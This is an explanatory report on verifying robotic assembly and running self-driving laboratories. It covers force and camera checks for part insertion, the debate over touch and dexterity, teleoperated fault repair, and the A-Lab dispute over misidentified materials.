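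*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robots, from human reviewers to programs, finds that when verdicts are easier to obtain and more frequent, a good score generally reveals less about the task. A person can examine a finished bracket closely once, but can't do so after every small movement of a practicing robot.

### What doesn't show up on camera

Even when nothing blocks the camera's view of the bracket, a gap beneath the motor may be too small to judge. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 40 centimeters of bench, each pixel spans about 0.2 millimeters, so a motor that stops half a millimeter short of the bottom differs from a fully seated one by two or three pixels. A closer camera would help, but the gripper might block its view.

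Small connectors pose the same problem. According to *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (2025), cameras often miss small alignment errors in parts the size of the thin ribbon cables used inside electronics, and people inserting these cables rely mainly on the force they feel.

A part can also start well and then jam. If a motor goes in slightly tilted, it slides until it touches the pocket at two points on opposite sides. For a small tilt, measured in radians, this happens at a depth of roughly

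depth ≈ clearance / tilt

With 0.3 millimeters of clearance and a tilt of 2 degrees (0.035 radians), the motor jams about 9 millimeters into the pocket. Pushing harder also increases friction at the two points where the motor touches the plastic, so the motor stays stuck or the pocket cracks.

A plug can look fully inserted even when its latch hasn't clicked or a metal contact inside has bent. It may pass a first electrical test, then come loose when the machine vibrates.

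Pictures also show little about how tight a joint is. A motor with twice the intended clearance looks the same once it is in its pocket, but it may rattle. A screw tightened twice as hard as it should be looks normal until the plastic cracks. In RoboBuilder, some robots failed because the builder had assembled the drivetrain too tightly. A technician would typically check for this by turning an axle by hand.

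### The force pattern of a good fit

A sensor at the robot's wrist can detect much of what the camera misses. The useful signals are the force along the direction of insertion, the sideways force, and the bending torque that tends to tip the part over.

| Moment | Good insertion | Jammed insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | A small force as the part touches the rim | Much the same |
| Alignment | Sideways force and bending torque fall as the part lines up | Both stay high or grow |
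| Sliding in | Low, fairly steady resistance while the part keeps moving | Resistance climbs and the part stops short |
| Latching, for a connector | Force builds up, then drops suddenly at the click | No sudden drop |
| End of travel | A sharp rise at the expected depth | A sharp rise too early |

Force and depth have to be read together. A rise to 20 newtons at the bottom of the pocket means the motor is seated, while the same rise 5 millimeters higher means something is blocking it.

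*Contact Harness* (2026) gives a VLM agent rules of this kind for plugging in connectors, with the same instructions for all 15 types. While the agent slides a plug across the socket to find the opening, it should keep the force below 10 newtons. During alignment the limit rises to 20 newtons, or 25 for larger plugs, and the agent adjusts position or angle, one at a time, to reduce the sideways force and bending torque. It may let go only after the forces have dropped back toward their starting level and several camera views show that the plug has engaged. If the plug still doesn't look fully inserted, the agent grips it again behind the plug's head and pushes.

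Robots can detect the click too. *On Motion Control and Machine Learning for Robotic Assembly* (2019) describes a way to recognize the brief jolt of a snap-fit from the torque in the robot's joints, without a separate force sensor. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) compared how well neural networks detected the click from different signals, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed clicks and false alarms. The networks scored 0.87 with force along the insertion direction and 0.86 with the effort in the robot's joints. They missed more clicks with touch sensors, sideways force or sound. These scores come from recordings cut to a fixed length. The same networks gave inconsistent results on live data, where they also had to work out when a click might be happening.

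### Checks built for one joint

The most reliable automatic checks use specific evidence from one joint. ENPIRE's check for inserted pins, for example, combined images with depth and force data. In *Towards High Precision* (2025), a program compares the force recording of each insertion with earlier ones to decide whether the part went in correctly. Only if the comparison is inconclusive, the system also takes a slower measurement of the part's height, because a part inserted the wrong way around stands higher.

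*MCFR* (2026) describes a robot that presses tiny connectors together to join circuit boards. An insertion counted as successful only if the connector was fully seated before the force reached 25 newtons, a limit based on the average peak force when people aligned the same connectors by hand. The robot succeeded in 397 of 400 trials (99.25%) across eight connector types. Long, slender connectors were the most likely to jam when slightly misaligned.

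A correct pass-or-fail result can miss differences in how well a part was inserted. *QBIT* (2025) points out that insertion methods with the same high success rate can press on the parts with very different forces. A rough insertion may weaken the bracket before its test begins. If the bracket then breaks under load, the AI engineer could wrongly blame the design. Saving the force recording with the test results would help rule out insertion damage.

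For the bracket, a set of narrow checks might look like this:

| Question | What a photo can show | More direct check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the motor in the pocket? | Usually enough | Not needed |
| Has it reached the bottom? | Only a large gap | Compare its height with the design |
| Has it jammed at an angle? | Only a visible lean | Sideways force and depth during insertion |
| Is it loose? | Very little | Push it with a known force and measure how far it moves |
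| Are the screws too tight? | Cracks, once it is too late | Torque while driving the screws |

Each check takes time to set up, but an AI engineer could save some of it by calculating the correct height of the seated motor from its own design. It could also make the joint easier to check, for instance by adding a printed edge that lines up with the top of the motor only when the motor is fully in. A camera could show that edge much more easily than the hidden bottom of the pocket. Someone would still have to find out how much force a normal insertion takes, because that force depends on the plastic and the printer.

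### Instruments and fingertips

For any single quantity in the table, an instrument can be far more precise than a person. A good micrometer measures to a few thousandths of a millimeter, but nobody could tell by touch that a pocket is 25.28 millimeters wide instead of 25.30. An instrument can also send its readings straight to the AI engineer and repeat a measurement a thousand times, which would tire a person.

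But an instrument measures only what someone has set it up to measure. A technician who runs a finger around the pocket may notice a ridge, a hairline crack or a greasy film without planning to look for them. A workshop would need several instruments to detect all of these, and a reason to use each one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, draws on decades of research into human touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others respond to stretching skin. Muscles and tendons add information about force. By comparison, the robot in *InsertAnything* reduces the contact at its fingertips to a single force with three components, and its policy updates its movements 15 times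 a second.

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden that show how much people depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anesthetic. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way around, and takes about four times as long.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

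Brooks wrote the essay in response to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which had announced plans to train humanoid robots on videos of people working with their hands. He argues that this won't make the robots dexterous, because the videos leave out the forces and touch sensations that guide a person's movements.

Training on large amounts of data beat hand-written rules in speech recognition, image labeling and language models, and advocates of learning from video can cite these successes. Brooks answers that in each case engineers had first worked out how to capture the right signal and prepare it for learning. Speech systems, for instance, built on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. There is no comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. He also suspects that people follow a plan and adjust it by touch as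 they go, while most robot policies map the current sensor readings directly to the next movement.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids, but parts of his argument can be checked against recent results.

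The woman in the match experiment still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the need for touch than it first seems. A prototype shop could accept a robot that took four times as long as a person, provided it didn't drop screws into the machine.

A robot may also get by with much simpler sensors than humanlike skin. ENPIRE's robots had cameras but no touch sensors on their fingertips, and they learned to insert pins almost perfectly, with retries. However, Xiao and colleagues also used the torque in the gripper's motor as a substitute for touch, and found it crucial for detecting slips and controlling the grip. ENPIRE therefore doesn't show that video alone is enough.

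InsertAnything challenges Brooks's point about recording touch. Its policies learned entirely from simulated forces, so nobody had to record what a person feels. The researchers also trained policies without force readings and compared the two on real parts with 0.02 millimeters of clearance:

| Shape of the part | Successes in 20 tries with fingertip force | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round | 20 | 15 |
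| Hexagonal | 20 | 10 |
| Triangular | 17 | 14 |
| L-shaped | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 75 of 80 | 45 of 80 |

The difference is much too large to be due to chance. In one failed try without force readings, the robot pressed so hard while searching for the hole that the part tipped over in its grip. When the researchers deliberately gave the robot a hole position up to 3 millimeters off, force readings raised the number of successes from 31 to 38 out of 45 tries and lowered the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons.

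Neither policy used a camera. Both started with the part already in the gripper and a hole position that a person had taught the robot by guiding its arm. The comparison shows that force data adds a great deal to position data, but a camera might have supplied some of the same information. One author works for the company that makes the touch sensors, but the effect is large enough that it is hard to dismiss for that reason.

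In simulation, the trained policy succeeded in 92% of insertions, while a conventional controller with the same force readings succeeded in less than 30%. This supports Brooks's view that learning how to use touch data matters as much as having it.

Other recent systems combine cameras, force and touch differently. In *Touch2Insert* (2026), a robot touches the socket to find its position and orientation. It inserted audio and Lightning plugs in nearly all of 20 tries each, even when its initial position estimate was up to 4 millimeters off. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) combined a single black-and-white camera with a force sensor and averaged a 92.8% success rate across five connectors after about an hour of demonstrations. Its developers consider that too low for industry, which needs close to 100%. The connector robot in MCFR did better by estimating the connector's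 position very precisely and using the force limit to check the result.

For close-fitting rigid parts, these results support Brooks's claim that contact matters. They also suggest that a few force readings can be enough, at least when the robot has practiced that kind of joint. Robots are already more precise than an estimate he endorsed from his colleague Benjie Holson, who put the precision of robots trained on demonstrations at about 1 to 3 centimeters.

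His broader claim concerns any task a person can do by hand, so inserting pegs and plugs barely tests it. Figure's humanoids at BMW had 5 millimeters of tolerance, and Gemini Robotics 2 usually failed to screw in a light bulb. Neither result shows dexterity close to what handling a match requires. A fair test would train the same robot hand twice on a wide range of tasks, once with touch data and once with video alone, then compare the two versions on tasks neither had practiced.

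Such a test should also cover loose wires. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) reports that in industry, people still plugged in connectors by hand on wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines. The paper's robot used force and vision, and the researchers redesigned the connector to make it easier to grip.

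## Laboratory robots and the people who keep them running

When a check finds that a part has slipped or jammed, someone has to fix the problem before the robot can continue. Prototype shops run by robots barely exist, so the best evidence on this work comes from self-driving laboratories in chemistry, biology and materials science.

### What "autonomous" means in a laboratory

Researchers grade these laboratories by autonomy, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. It places a few laboratories at the fourth level, meaning they can design, run and analyze experiments with little human intervention. One of these is BEAR, which prints and crushes plastic parts.

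Ross King, whose group built an early robot scientist called Adam, rates autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. BEAR seems to fit only level 3, because people set its goal and decide which experiments it can run. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) also argues that laboratories should report reliability separately from autonomy. A laboratory can choose all its own experiments and still need someone to pick up a dropped sample every hour.

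### Why small faults stop the work

According to Wu and colleagues, many laboratory arms follow fixed programs and need every object to be in an exact place. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rise of the Robochemist* that a spill or a misplaced vial can make an entire workflow fail.

The instruments also come from different makers and decades. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes laboratories where some equipment still uses serial cables and the rest uses USB, Ethernet or a manufacturer's own protocol. If a balance stops responding, the program that moves the arm may not detect it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that connecting instruments, procedures and data takes a lot of repeated engineering even after someone has automated the written procedure.

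Most laboratories have little ability to recover once something has gone wrong. The software would have to detect the fault, work out what happened and find a safe way back to a known state. If it went on to the next step after a vial was dropped, it might heat an empty holder. King lists diagnosing and recovering from failed experiments among the milestones that autonomous laboratories still have to reach.

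When a robot fails at a step, stopping is often better than carrying on. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, warns about liquid-handling robots that fail to complete a step properly but record no error. The bad result then enters the data, and the software uses it to choose later experiments.

### Repairing faults through a remote arm

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether people could clear such faults by teleoperation. The operator watches video from a camera on the robot's wrist and steers a small arm with a 3D mouse, a desktop controller with a knob that the operator can push, pull, tilt and twist. Moving the knob further makes the arm move faster.

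The researchers staged three faults:

| Fault | What had gone wrong | What the operator had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupted transfer | The robot had stopped while moving a vial | Lift the vial out of one holder and put it in another |
| Missing holder | A vial holder wasn't in its place | Find the holder, fetch it and put it where it belonged |
| Dropped vial | A glass vial had fallen during a transfer | Tilt the gripper, pick up the vial and put it in its holder |

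Six men with little experience of teleoperation made 86 attempts in total. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, stretched too far, left its permitted area or pressed hard enough to trigger a safety stop.

The study compared two ways of steering the gripper. In the coupled mode, the knob controlled all six movements, three of travel and three of rotation. In the decoupled mode, the knob controlled travel and one rotation, while four keys tilted the gripper.

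Operators succeeded in 70.5% of attempts with the coupled mode and 80.4% with the decoupled mode. For the interrupted transfer, the rates were 71% and 86%. The vial fitted snugly in its holder and had to come out straight. With the coupled mode, operators could easily tilt the gripper by accident while lifting, and even a slight tilt could jam the vial and trigger the safety stop.

With only about 43 attempts per mode, the ten-point difference in overall success could easily be due to chance. The difference in speed is more convincing. Successful repairs were 25.6 seconds faster on average with the decoupled mode, and the reported statistical test implies that all six operators were faster with it. But Wu and colleagues don't report which mode the operators tried first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

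A second study tested how quickly eight operators learned to steer the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded on their first two tries, but all of them succeeded on the sixth. Successful tries without guidance took about 77 seconds on average, so six tries amount to roughly eight minutes of practice. The researchers then demonstrated two routes and asked the operators to copy them. Average times fell to about 40 seconds, though the operators had also had more practice by then.

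Many failures occurred because the arm had stretched too far or reached a singularity, a position in which it can't move its gripper in some direction. Wu and colleagues measured how close the arm came to one with the index

*w* = √det(*J Jᵀ*)

where *J* is the matrix that converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the gripper. The index falls to zero at a singularity. It dropped while an operator was reaching for the fallen vial, and the arm also came close to hitting itself. The researchers calculated this only afterward, but software could warn an operator during the repair.

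In a final demonstration, one operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware, throw away sharp waste and wipe a whiteboard. Nobody had to enter the workspace. The demonstration shows that a simple gripper can do a wide range of repair work when a person makes the decisions, but not how long the work takes or how reliably other operators could do it.

The staged faults were also simpler than many real ones, and none required the operator to find out why an instrument had given a strange reading. The researchers didn't test whether software could detect the faults or plan the repairs.

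Remote repair could let one person look after several robots. Suppose a workshop has four robots, each of which stops three times an hour, and each repair takes two minutes. The operator then spends 24 minutes of every hour on repairs and has the rest for other work. But if one repair in five fails, as in the decoupled trials, someone has to walk over to a robot two or three times an hour. Remote repair has to be more reliable than it was for these beginners before a workshop can run with nobody nearby.

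Zhu and colleagues suggest training robots on recordings of the corrections people make by teleoperation. If a laboratory's robots dropped vials every day, it would soon have many recorded examples of how to pick one up.

### The routine work that remains

Much of the work that people do in automated laboratories is ordinary upkeep. King's review mentions technicians who load plates, open packages, replace pipette tips, move samples and deal with faults. Most of these jobs have a close equivalent in a prototype shop:

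| In a laboratory | In a prototype shop |
| --- | --- |
| Loading plates into a machine | Putting parts into trays and fixtures |
| Opening packages of supplies | Unpacking screws, motors and sensors |
| Replacing pipette tips | Replacing drill bits and printer nozzles |
| Moving samples between instruments | Carrying parts from the printer to the bench |
| Clearing faults | Freeing a jammed part or finding a dropped screw |

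Each job may take only a minute or two, but the machines stop if nobody does it. For example, a pipetting robot normally takes a new plastic tip for each sample to avoid contamination, and a standard rack holds 96 tips. An experiment with 960 samples would use ten racks, even with only one transfer per sample.

Opening packages is awkward to automate because suppliers use different bags, boxes and seals, nearly all designed to be opened by hand. A laboratory that uses enough of one product can ask for packaging that suits its machine, but a prototype shop buying three motors has to accept the supplier's standard packaging.

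Zhu and colleagues also point out that laboratory records often leave out small adjustments and decisions people make while setting up an experiment. These omissions can make a laboratory look less dependent on people than it is. They also make the experiment harder to repeat, because an unrecorded adjustment may be the reason it worked.

### Choosing the next action from what happened

To recover without a person's help, a robot has to base its next action on what has happened, even when that differs from the plan. *Labference* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory tasks published in November, tests this ability.

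In one task, a robot loads two tubes of equal mass into a centrifuge, which spins samples at high speed. The tubes have to sit opposite each other to balance the rotor. In a rotor with 12 slots, a tube in slot 1 has to be matched by one in slot 7. If the robot aims for slot 1 but puts the first tube in slot 2, the second has to go in slot 8. A robot that kept to its original plan and used slot 7 would leave the rotor unbalanced, even if it inserted the second tube perfectly.

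So far, the published results cover only an easier weighing task. A sample is already on the scale, and the robot has to add a 10-, 20-, 50- or 100-gram weight to reach a target. If the scale reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the robot should add the 50-gram weight.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
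| GPT-based controller | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The first two are VLAs, each trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. Picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time, so neither model did better than guessing. In one trial the scale read 170 grams and the target was 180, but π0.5 chose the 100-gram weight and successfully placed it on the scale.

The GPT-based controller chose the right weight in all ten trials but failed to complete two of them. The report links these failures to weights slipping or falling from the gripper. With so few trials, the controller's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Its trials weren't matched with those of the VLAs, so the exact differences aren't reliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in choosing weights.

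The controller was also slow, needing about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model was computing, but a real sample could cool, dry out or keep reacting during the wait. A half-finished plastic bracket can usually wait half an hour unless it has glue setting.

These results show that a language model can use a reading to choose the right weight. They are weaker evidence about recovery, because the easy task needs only one correct transfer. The harder versions would test recovery better, because in them the robot has to respond to where its earlier placements ended up.

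### A-Lab and the problem of judging results

A laboratory can also carry out every step correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The best-known example is A-Lab, a materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 it tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes three stations linked by robot arms. The first weighed out powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and moved the mixture to a heat-resistant cup called a crucible to dry. An arm then loaded the crucibles into one of four furnaces, which held up to eight samples each and baked them for four hours. At the last station, a machine ground up each cooled sample by shaking it with a ball. An arm then poured the powder through a mesh onto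 a holder and put the holder in an X-ray instrument.

A-Lab's software chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. If it estimated that less than half of the product was the intended compound, it tried another recipe. Over 17 days, the lab tested 355 recipes, or about 21 a day, and reportedly made 41 of the 58 compounds.

People chose A-Lab's 58 targets from a list produced by software. They loaded the powders, vials, balls and crucibles, refilled the powders, and washed the X-ray holders when the clean ones ran out. When the software couldn't match a measurement well, they analyzed it themselves. They also reground some of the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, an extra step that A-Lab's software couldn't order. This produced two more of the target compounds.

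The dispute was about identifying the products. X-rays scattered by a crystalline powder form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. In a method called Rietveld refinement, an analyst identifies a compound by adjusting a model of its crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A-Lab did the refinement automatically.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab hadn't made any new materials. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a more random arrangement of atoms. For example, a predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regular positions, while a known one has the same metals mixed randomly across those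 positions. If the metals scatter X-rays similarly, the two crystals' X-ray patterns can be almost identical, so a good match with the predicted crystal doesn't rule out the known one.

The critics did not dispute that the robots had done the physical work, and they found it impressive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Chemistry World (2024) also quoted Susan Latturner, a chemist not involved in either paper. She said that until software could handle such mixing of atoms, a knowledgeable person would have to determine what the laboratory had made.

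The A-Lab team later checked the X-ray patterns by hand. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily to science.

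If the four inconclusive compounds count as failures, A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, instead of the original 71%. The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favor, but the two sides still disagree about how many products the software identified correctly. The original team did the re-analysis, although outside reviewers checked it.

In a self-driving laboratory, a wrong identification affects which experiments the robots run next, as well as the final count. A false success ends the search for a better recipe, and a false failure makes the robots test recipes that nobody needs. The software dates from 2023, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But even a better model would need a different measurement if the X-ray pattern didn't contain enough information to tell two compounds apart.

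### From vials to prototype parts

An AI engineer could run into the same problem as A-Lab. Suppose a robot fits the motor into its bracket, runs the motor for five minutes and records that the bracket held. The bracket may have held under full load, or the brake may have slipped so that the motor never reached full load. The AI engineer needs a separate measurement of the load to tell which happened.

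The A-Lab team could check its results years later because it had kept the X-ray patterns. A prototype shop should likewise save its force readings, temperatures, photographs and broken parts. If it keeps only a list of passes and failures, nobody can correct a mistake without building the prototype again.

Remote repair should also work for some workshop faults, such as a dropped bracket or missing tray, which are much like a dropped vial or missing holder. Jammed parts would be harder, because the Livermore controller sends commands to the arm but passes no force back to the operator's hand. The operators had trouble pulling a snug vial straight out of its holder, and a motor stuck in a printed pocket could be even harder to remove. To free it, they would probably need to feel the resistance or at least see force readings on the screen.

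The biggest difference between laboratory work and prototyping is that laboratories use standard containers. Sample plates in biology laboratories have the same footprint, about 128 by 85 millimeters, whoever makes them. One gripper can therefore be used for thousands of experiments, and a routine for picking up a fallen vial remains useful for years. Prototype parts change from one project to the next, so a routine for recovering a particular bracket might never be needed again.

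Laboratory samples are also usually easier to replace than prototype parts. Only 37% of A-Lab's recipes produced their target, which was acceptable because each failure used a little powder and furnace time. A prototype shop may have a single machined rotor that took three weeks to arrive. If there's a risk of damaging it, the robot should probably stop and call a person instead of trying to recover.

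Standard equipment around the prototype could make up for some of this. A workshop could keep its parts in identical trays, use the same few sizes of screw, and mount each new fixture on the same base plate. A sloping tray under the assembly area would collect dropped screws in one place, where the arm could reach them without stretching close to a singularity.
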